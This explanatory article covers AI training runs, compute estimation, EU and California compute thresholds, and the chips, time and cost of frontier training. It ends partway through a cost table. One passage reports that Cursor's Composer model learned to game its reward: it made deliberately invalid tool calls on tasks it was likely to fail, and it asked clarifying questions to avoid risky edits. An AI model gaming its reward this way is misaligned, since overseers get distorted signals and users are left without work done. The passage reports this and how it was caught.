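# Training compute and the oversight of large AI training runs

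## What happens in a training run

A large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters, or weights. Training is the computation that sets them. A training run is one continuous process in which a program works through data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters, starting from random values or from the values set by earlier training. A run for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, can use tens of thousands of specialised chips for months.

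Engineers measure the work of training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it, while FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip performs per second. Governments took an interest in training compute because models trained with more of it have mostly been more capable, and because developers can estimate it before training starts. Some laws now set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer has legal duties such as reporting or testing. How well these thresholds work depends partly on algorithmic efficiency (how little compute a method needs to reach a given capability), which keeps improving.

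### One step, repeated

A language model reads and produces tokens, units of text that are often a short word or part of one. Most of its training consists of predicting the next token in existing text. Given the words "The capital of France is", for example, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The right answer is the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label the data.

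A formula then turns the guess into a single number called the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 0.20, the loss is about 1.61. At a probability of 0.90 the loss would be about 0.11, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero.

Then comes the adjustment. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the model and finds, for every parameter, whether nudging it up would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. In the simplest version, every parameter then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

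new value = old value − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is very small, so the next time similar words come up, the model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.21 instead of 0.20. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, describes weights as the strengths of connections between simple processing units, which is a fair description of what the updates change. Most large runs also keep a running record of recent slopes for each parameter, called the optimiser state, and use it to smooth the updates. This record matters when a run stops and restarts.

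Each step has to be small because one sentence is weak evidence about language in general, and a step large enough to make the model predict it exactly would damage its predictions for everything else. So the program averages the slopes over a large batch of text, moves the parameters slightly, and goes on to the next batch. The K2 Team, a group at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, published the logs, data and intermediate states of six models with *K2-Horizon* (2026), so outsiders can see how such a run goes. The leading companies' runs are larger, but those companies publish much less about them. The K2 Team's largest model took in about 34 million tokens per step over 450,000 steps, or about 15 trillion tokens in total. The total has to be so large in large part because much of what users want from a model, such as an unusual programming language or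 a minor point of medicine, appears in only a small fraction of the text.

A single chip could not train the largest K2 model. The finished weights take up 758 gigabytes, and each of the team's chips holds 141. Training needs several times more memory than the weights alone, because the slopes and the optimiser state have to fit as well. One such chip would also need more than a century at realistic speeds. Developers therefore use a cluster of many accelerators (chips such as GPUs and TPUs, built for this kind of arithmetic) connected by fast links. In the K2 cluster, the eight chips in each server divide every layer of the model among themselves, while different servers process different parts of the batch. Each chip stores only a share of the model and fetches what else it needs, one layer at a time. The servers pool their slopes in every step so that the whole model gets one common update.

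Chips exchange a lot of data during every training step, and a chip that is waiting for data does no useful arithmetic. Utilisation, the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, is well below 100% even in good clusters, and slow links would reduce it much further. Large runs have therefore mostly used many chips connected by fast links rather than computers spread over the internet.

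### From first experiments to release

In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict very large amounts of data. This stage is too expensive for trial and error, so developers settle the main choices beforehand by testing them on small models, which they don't use afterwards. The K2 team trained models of several sizes and found that the best learning rate fell roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large needs about half the rate. The team used that rule to guide the rates for the big runs and halved its planned batch size after similar tests.

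Other staff collect text, code and images, remove duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest into tokens. Much of this data no longer comes from people. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2 pre-training data are synthetic, which generally means that existing AI models wrote or rewrote them. This stage produces a dataset and no new model, but making the dataset may already have taken a lot of inference (running a trained model to produce output).

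Then the big run starts, and the training step repeats for weeks or months. Every so often the cluster saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters at that moment. The last checkpoint of pre-training is a "base model". It has most of the knowledge that the final model will have, but it is awkward to use. For example, it may respond to a question with more questions, because text on the internet often follows one question with another.

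Frontier developers now add a stage called mid-training between pre-training and post-training, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026). In the K2 models, this stage still trained the model to predict the next token, but it used less data, chosen more carefully, and much longer documents. Developers have not settled where mid-training belongs. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) places it in base-model training, while the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) places it in post-training. Any rule that applies only to "pre-training" will therefore leave it unclear whether mid-training is covered.

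All the later training is usually called post-training, and most of it takes one of two forms. In fine-tuning, the step works much as before, but the data are worked examples of the behaviour the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task instead of imitating text, a checker scores the attempt, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For its largest model, the K2 team ran reinforcement learning separately in five areas, including search and tool use. The model acted in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), on a search engine or with a simulated user. The team merged the five resulting sets of parameters into one, which took a few minutes, and then fine-tuned the merged model to fix weaknesses found in tests. A model may therefore be taking actions with real tools well before it is finished.

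*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook on reinforcement learning, points out that at the frontier these stages form a loop, though diagrams usually show them as a line. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model known for its step-by-step reasoning, went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning twice, and its best answers from the first round became training data for the second. When the loop ends, the developer has a checkpoint that people can use.

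Throughout this process, developers evaluate successive checkpoints for skill, lost abilities and dangerous abilities, and they often do more training in response to the results. The evaluations produce evidence in the form of scores, reports and, in the most demanding form, a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that an activity is acceptably safe.

Companies then use many models internally before releasing them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model before or without public release, as a separate phase between research and external deployment. Internal use can reveal problems that the tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited staff use of a model built for long tasks had shown new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had not caught,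 and that the company paused access.

The public usually gets a system on release, meaning one or more models combined with components such as a chat window, filters and web access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system. Some developers also publish the model's parameters for anyone to download. Using a model does not change its parameters. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, for example, that praising a chatbot for a good answer has no effect on them. To update the model, the developer trains it further and replaces the released version with a new checkpoint, normally without repeating pre-training.

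### What counts as one run

A model's name can mean the finished product, the training run that produced it, or the whole research programme behind it. A run is the process that produces a particular set of parameters, and a model is a design together with those parameters. A research programme is everything a developer does to produce the model, including failed attempts. The K2 programme, for example, released six models with logs of 58 runs and 380 checkpoints, and the 58 runs do not seem to include the small-scale tests.

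Several runs can thus go into one model, and one line of work can also split into several models. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two reinforcement-learning runs, each from a different fine-tuned checkpoint, and treats the results as two separate models ready for use. The word "run" also applies to training after pre-training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Discussions of compute often use the word more narrowly. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, estimates of training compute typically cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU's AI Act adds up all the computation meant to enhance a model before deployment.

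Interruptions are the easiest case, because a run that stops and resumes is still one run. The restarted process loads the saved parameters and optimiser state and continues the same task. The K2 cluster saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, because hardware faults are routine at this scale. Sometimes the loss suddenly jumped. The standard response was to resume from the latest checkpoint, but during pre-training of the largest model the team went back further 40 times. On one stretch, the loss kept jumping at almost the same step each time it was replayed, until the team rewound about 3,500 steps. The discarded steps still used computation, even if they left nothing in the finished model, so anyone carefully counting a run's compute has to state whether the total includes them.

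Midway through, after 210,000 steps, the team changed the mix of data, discarded the optimiser state, raised the learning rate again from near zero and reset the step counter to one. It calls what followed phase 2 of the same pre-training. That seems right, since the parameters carried over and the task stayed the same. But the team could have counted the two phases as separate runs, each about half the size, without any technical obstacle. If a legal duty depends on the size of a run, it makes sense to measure the run by following the parameters from checkpoint to checkpoint, however the developer labels the phases.

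A developer can build a new model on an older base. Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pre-training on data that was mostly code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor started from the same Kimi checkpoint again for Composer 2.5, so all three models share one original pre-training run. Cursor's runs were new, and Composer 2 is a new model by any everyday standard, but it inherited a great deal from Kimi K2.5. A full count of the computation behind it therefore includes both what Moonshot had already done and what Cursor added.

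In EU practice, whether further training counts as part of the same model's lifecycle depends partly on who does it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that later development by the same provider belongs to that lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release. For modifications by another company, the guidelines use a threshold of a third of the original compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, questions this threshold and mentions cases in which fine-tuning with far less compute quickly changed what a model could do.

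The definitions are hardest to apply when training has no clear end. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' reactions to Composer into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and deploys it, as often as every five hours. A single chat still changes nothing by itself, but it can contribute to an update the same day. Each cycle is a small run that ends in a checkpoint, but because each starts from the parameters the last one produced, the cycles also form one run with no planned end. The model is no longer one fixed set of parameters, since users see a single product name while the parameters behind it change several times a day. A developer that retrains a model every few weeks faces the same problem, but has more time to test each version.

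Training can change a model in ways its developer did not want. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. It also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it had not written could not lower its reward. Cursor started counting invalid calls as failures, and it caught the second habit through monitoring and changed the reward. Both habits came from training on live use, so a one-time inspection before release could easily have missed them.

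## How training compute is counted

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares it to the distance a car has travelled, rather than the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of the A100, an older Nvidia chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. The notation 10^20 means a 1 followed by 20 zeros, and each increase of 1 in the exponent multiplies the number by ten.

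Developers and outside researchers estimate the total number of operations rather than counting them one by one. They base the estimate either on the size of the model and the amount of training data or on the number of chips and how long they ran.

### Estimating from parameters and tokens

For most language models, the first method needs only two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, including repeats. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI, the European Commission (2025) gives the example of a model trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, for which D is about 10 trillion.

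The 6 comes from the two passes of a training step. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter for every token. In the backward pass, the chip computes two sets of slopes for each layer: how the loss depends on the layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's inputs. The second set is used to compute the slopes for the preceding layer. Each set takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four. The research institute Epoch AI calculates that the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass when batches are large. With small batches the ratio is closer to three, because the chip adjusts the parameters once per batch and this adjustment becomes a noticeable share of the work.

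Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is far from today's frontier, but Meta published the figures needed to calculate its training compute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and that Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's published total.

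The formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the ones before it. This computation grows with the length of text the model reads at once. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used the formula to study how models improve with size, and the omission made little difference because its models read 1,024 tokens at a time. Llama read 8,192 tokens at a time in its main pre-training, and the fuller version of the formula adds about 4% to the total at that length. Meta extended the length to about 131,000 tokens in a later stage, for which the fuller version would add about two-thirds. NVIDIA's own operation count for the same model is about 9% above the simple formula at 8,192 tokens.

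The Commission's guidelines seem to misstate when Kaplan and colleagues' shortcut works. It works if the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) is well above a twelfth of the text length, but the guidelines use the number of parameters instead of the width. Any language model has far more parameters than a twelfth of its text length, so the test as written excludes no models, even those trained on very long texts.

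### Models that use only some of their parameters

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning that every token passes through all its parameters. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, whose layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts. Each token passes through only a few of these blocks. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models. Parameters that a token skips require no arithmetic, so N should be the number of active parameters. For DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

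*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses the same method for a more recent open-weight model, Trinity Large. The last column below shows the result of mistakenly using all the parameters.

| Model | Active parameters | All parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | If all parameters counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
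| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 400 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^25 |

Counting all parameters instead of only the active ones would make DeepSeek-V3's total 18 times too high and Trinity Large's 31 times too high, lifting both over 10^25 FLOP, the main threshold in EU law. In the Commission's version of the formula, N stands for all parameters, but that version is offered only for dense models. The Commission's general rule is to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass, so only active parameters count. *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, still lists complex architectures among the difficulties and identifies a need for standardised methods.

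### Estimating from chips and time

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, performs 8.75 × 10^19 operations per second at 35% utilisation. It passes 10^25 FLOP after about 32 hours and 10^26, the threshold in California law, after about 13 days. In 90 days it reaches 6.8 × 10^26. At 25% utilisation, it would need more than 18 days to reach 10^26.

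Llama 3.1 405B can be used to check the two methods against each other. Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page with Meta's figures for the whole model family, lists 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 for the 405B model. The H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s at the precision Meta used, and Meta reports utilisation of 38% to 43%. Multiplying these figures gives between 4.2 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 10% to 24% more than the first method gives. Meta's paper lists more than 400 interruptions, so some of the chip-hours probably went to crashes and restarts. Others may have gone to post-training, which the 15.6 trillion tokens don't cover.

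The two methods are not fully independent. NVIDIA calculates utilisation by dividing the operations the model needed by the operations the chips could have performed in the same time, so a developer's utilisation figure already depends on an operation count. Outsiders usually have to assume a utilisation figure. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the institute fills in its database of models, puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30% to 50%. It recommends the first method when there is enough information to use it.

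Estimates based on chip-hours can also be wrong when training uses low-precision arithmetic. Chips work faster when they store each number in fewer bits, and the H100's peak speed doubles to 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 8 bits instead of 16. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training that mixes 8-bit arithmetic with higher precision. DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but the same peak speeds for this kind of arithmetic. Dividing the first method's figure of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by that time gives about 327 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which is 33% of the 16-bit peak but only 17% of the 8-bit peak. Someone who knew only that the training was 8-bit, and assumed an ordinary 40% utilisation, would get 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the first method's figure.

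The Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. Epoch AI also gives an 8-bit operation as much weight as a 16-bit one, even though it is less precise. This keeps the count simple, but two runs with the same total may have needed very different amounts of hardware.

### What belongs in the total

Heim and Koessler want regulators to count only pre-training. They argue that fine-tuning typically adds about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. Developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so recounting each time would be impractical. Their position was reasonable in 2024, but their percentages come from before developers put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning.

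EU law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. For this threshold, the European Commission tells developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose, and for that one developers count only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. The difference matters most when models generate their own training material.

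In reinforcement learning, the model first generates attempts, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and then trains on them, which takes about six. If the developer trains on every attempt, the total is eight operations per active parameter for each token. If it keeps only one attempt in four, the model generates four tokens for each one it trains on, and the total rises to 14. The usual formula counts only six for each kept token, so it would miss more than half the computation. The guidelines don't mention this case by name, but developers must count the generation of non-public synthetic data, including discarded data, which seems to cover it. They can leave out the training of a reward model (a separate model that scores the attempts), but running the reward model isn't on the list of exemptions, so it probably counts.

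In the Commission's example for synthetic data, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. A model with as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V3 would need roughly 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP to generate the 10 trillion synthetic tokens in the K2 team's pre-training data. If those tokens were only a tenth of what the model generated, the total would be 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

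Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. Read literally, this exemption would let a developer lower its count by publishing its synthetic data.

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, gets similar treatment. The developer doesn't have to count the compute that trained the "parent" model, but does have to count the compute used to generate any outputs that aren't public. Meta used Llama 3.1 405B to improve its smaller models during post-training. The smallest has 8 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fiftieth of the large model's total. That count includes none of the compute used to train the large model. If Meta had instead started the small model from the large one's weights, all 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of the large model's training would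 count. The same rule applies when a developer merges several sets of weights, as the K2 team did after reinforcement learning.

This distinction is easy to apply, since a developer knows whether it copied weights. It is harder to defend as a measure of what went into the model, because a model can also gain capabilities by training on text that another model generated.

Abandoned runs mostly don't count. The Commission exempts experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them, as well as purely diagnostic tests such as safety evaluations. But if a developer builds on a checkpoint from an abandoned run, the compute used to produce that checkpoint counts. It is less clear whether to count rewound steps, like those in the K2 team's largest run. A count based on the final number of tokens leaves them out, while a count based on chip-hours includes them unless the developer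 subtracts them.

### California's rules and modified models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has a much shorter counting rule. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't escape the threshold by switching to whole-number arithmetic. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law covers developers from the start of a run, so the compute they intend to use matters too. The definition has no rule for synthetic data, distillation or rewound steps, and no margin of error.

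It is also unclear how these definitions apply when one company modifies another's model. A lightly fine-tuned copy of a frontier model still seems to be a frontier model, because the total includes the original run. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that a company that does only the light fine-tuning is not a frontier developer. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have treated a fine-tuned model as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

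The Commission's cutoff for modifiers is one third of the original model's training compute. A company that retrains all of Llama 3.1 405B's parameters would reach it at about 5.2 trillion tokens. The Commission chose a fraction because adding the same data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed number would have treated large and small models differently. A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as the whole DeepSeek-V3 run. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the cutoff in 2025.

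None of these EU counting rules is strictly binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### How far apart honest estimates can be

When the developer has full records and everyone agrees on what to include, the remaining differences are small. One is whether N, the number of parameters, includes embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues excluded them, whereas the later Chinchilla scaling study included them. The table for Llama 3.1's 128,000-token vocabulary holds about 0.5% of the parameters in the 405-billion-parameter model and about 7% in the 8-billion-parameter version.

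The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure. This margin covers most technical disagreements, but it also allows a developer to honestly report a figure below the threshold for a model that exceeded it. For example, a developer could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model whose true total was 1.04 × 10^25.

Much larger gaps appear when one of the inputs is wrong. One of the Commission's examples is an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters that used 370,000 H100 hours. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. *UberWeb* lists a model of the same size, Llama-3.2-1B, with 9 trillion tokens and 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, a twelfth as much. They may well be the same model. A model this small would need about 108 trillion tokens to reach the Commission's figure by the token method, three times the largest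 dataset in *UberWeb*'s list. So either the real utilisation was far below 50%, or the chip-hours included other work. The two figures also fall on opposite sides of the 10^23 threshold.

Heim and Koessler don't think the exact method matters much, because the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% error equals a little over two months of growth, and a twelvefold error equals almost two years.

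Outsiders' estimates are the most uncertain, since outsiders often know neither the number of tokens nor the chip-hours. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades, each with a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The range extends a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. When even such reports are missing, Epoch AI can estimate compute from a model's test scores, based on how much compute such scores normally take. It warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects test scores, since that would be circular. A model with a speculative estimate of 10^25 FLOP could be far below the EU's threshold or well above California's.

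## What a frontier run takes in data, chips, time and money

Developers publish some of these inputs and keep others secret. Token counts are mostly known for open-weight models, and publicly traded companies must disclose what they spend. For closed models, most figures on cluster size, run length and cost per run are outside estimates, often from Epoch AI. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*, a chart based on Epoch AI's database, marks which compute totals developers reported and which Epoch AI estimated.

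### Data

Recent large open models trained on roughly 15 to 36 trillion tokens. The K2, Llama, DeepSeek and Trinity models are at the low end, and the largest dataset listed in *UberWeb* is at the top. A long novel has about 150,000 tokens, so 15 trillion tokens is about as much text as 100 million such novels.

The leading companies rarely publish token counts for their closed models, so outsiders guess. In a LessWrong reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters and trained on 60 tokens per active parameter, which makes 27 trillion tokens and, by the usual formula, 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Nesov had just lowered his guess to fit a new statement from Anthropic about its training compute, so the agreement between them isn't evidence for either. The token count is at least in the same range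 as the open models'.

Most of the raw data comes from the web, and developers discard much of it. For Llama 3, Meta extracted the text from web pages and removed duplicate pages and any lines repeated across many pages, such as cookie warnings. It then dropped pages that failed simple tests, such as a check for repetitive text, and used small models to select the best of the remaining pages. In the final mix, about half the tokens were general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. Developers can use similar filters to remove dangerous knowledge.

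Synthetic data now makes up much of some training sets. The K2 team had about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for a model trained on about 15 trillion tokens. An existing model can rewrite a messy web page as a clear explanation, or write thousands of worked problems on a subject that the web covers poorly. The chips that generate this text may not be used in the run that trains on it.

Reinforcement learning needs tasks more than text, because the model writes the text it learns from. A task consists of an instruction, an environment to act in (such as a folder of code) and a way to score the result. Developers can have the model try the same task many times, so the number of tasks is a poor guide to how much training they will support. Scoring the results well is the hard part, as Cursor found with its model's invalid tool calls.

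### Chips and power

Developers use several kinds of chips, so Epoch AI converts them all into "H100-equivalents". According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, one unit is the peak 8-bit speed of a single H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers were using for all purposes in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
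|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity over time. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compares the last figure to the demand of about 1.5 million American homes. Because newer chips do more work per watt, OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold over those two years while its electrical capacity grew about ninefold. Electrical capacity alone therefore understates how fast a developer's computing power is growing.

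The other estimates rest on weaker evidence. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that Google and Meta own very large numbers of chips but also use them for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Outsiders don't know exactly how many of those chips go to the companies' AI labs. For Anthropic, part of the evidence is an internal memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Together the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power.

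The largest single sites now draw about as much power as a big power station produces. A mid-2026 Epoch AI summary listed the Amazon site that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest known, with about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion in capital costs. By November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* ranked SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee first. Epoch AI's May estimates put its owner's target for the site at about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Outsiders can follow construction at this scale through satellite images and permits, but these don't show who is using the chips. SpaceX, for example, has agreed to rent all of its older Colossus 1 site and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, for up to $15 billion a year.

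A site can also do many jobs at once, and a single training run rarely needs the whole site for long. If the whole New Carlisle site could work on one run in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, it would take a little over ten days to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated total for the largest known run.

Using that many chips on one run is difficult because they have to exchange data at every step. The slopes for Llama 3.1 405B's 405 billion parameters fill 810 gigabytes when stored at 16 bits each. Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 H100s with about 16 million tokens in each batch, which works out to roughly one step every six seconds. A connection of one gigabit per second, like a fast home line, would need almost two hours to send the slopes once. Meta gave its chips 400-gigabit links and divided the slopes among the chips, so the exchange could take place within each step.

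### Time

Llama 3.1 405B's 30.84 million chip-hours would take 78 days on 16,384 chips. DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours come to 57 days on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used to train it. Epoch AI studied 38 language models released after 2020, each among the five largest by compute at release, and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% range: 1.3 to 1.5).

Epoch AI expects this growth to stop, because a longer run has to start earlier. Suppose a developer wants to release a model on a fixed date. Starting a year earlier gives it another year of computation, but it has to use the chips and methods of a year before. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year and that chips deliver about 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. Each extra year therefore costs the run a factor of 3 × 1.35, or about 4. If T is the length of the run in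 years, its value in up-to-date compute is proportional to

T × 4.05^(−T)

This is highest when T = 1 / ln(4.05), or 0.71 years. That is 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's median estimate, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If training times keep growing at the same rate, frontier runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

A developer that exceeds the limit by a few months loses little, because by the same formula a run of six months or a year still gets about 94% of the best possible value. The best length depends more on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length falls to under six months, so a developer that expects rapid progress has good reason to keep runs short and start new ones often. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since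 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, compute will grow more slowly unless developers add chips faster or spread runs over more clusters.

A run of several months also has to survive hardware failures. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and Meta traced about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, most often in the GPUs and their memory. The individual chips were fairly reliable, with a rate of one unexpected interruption per chip in almost six years. But the chips were working on one task, so a single failure could stop them all, and this happened about every three hours. At the same failure rate, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour.

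Without checkpoints, such a run would never finish. If failures come at random at the rate Meta saw, the chance of getting through one day without an unexpected stop is about 1 in 2,300. With checkpoints, each failure wastes on average half the time between saves, plus the time to restart. Saving once an hour would lose about 16% of Meta's computation, while saving every ten minutes would lose less than 3%. Meta reported that it kept the cluster doing useful training more than 90% of the time. Large runs therefore routinely leave behind a long series of saved models.

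### Money and growth

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six, according to Epoch AI. Its mid-2026 summary lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That figure is Epoch AI's estimate, not xAI's. Epoch AI also notes that it has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025, so the trend is much better established up to then than for 2026.

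Later estimates are higher. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, quotes a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the model took around 10^27 FLOP, and says this roughly fits the long-term trend. *my picture of the present in ai*, a LessWrong page, calculates a similar figure for Mythos and for an OpenAI model called Spud. It starts from 300 megawatts, enough for about 200,000 H100s, and assumes three months of 8-bit training at 40% utilisation, which gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The arithmetic is sound, but the 300 megawatts are an assumption about how much of a developer's total power supply went to one run, and training at 16 bits would halve the result.

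In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, has since released data on how well the company's models predict text after pre-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports his statement that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used less than 10^26 FLOP. According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that this includes post-training. Nesov points out that Mythos and its public counterpart, Fable, may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models, and in one calculation he assumes 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5. Estimates for Anthropic's largest released models thus differ by a factor of about four, and at the low end they used less compute than Grok 4 did in 2025, so the largest run of a given year need not produce the best model.

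To turn operations into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI study, use a simple formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. They assume $1.50 to $3.00 for an hour on an H800. Taking $2 an hour and, where the chip-hours aren't known, 40% utilisation gives these rough costs:

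| Run | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million | $6 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31 million | $62 million |
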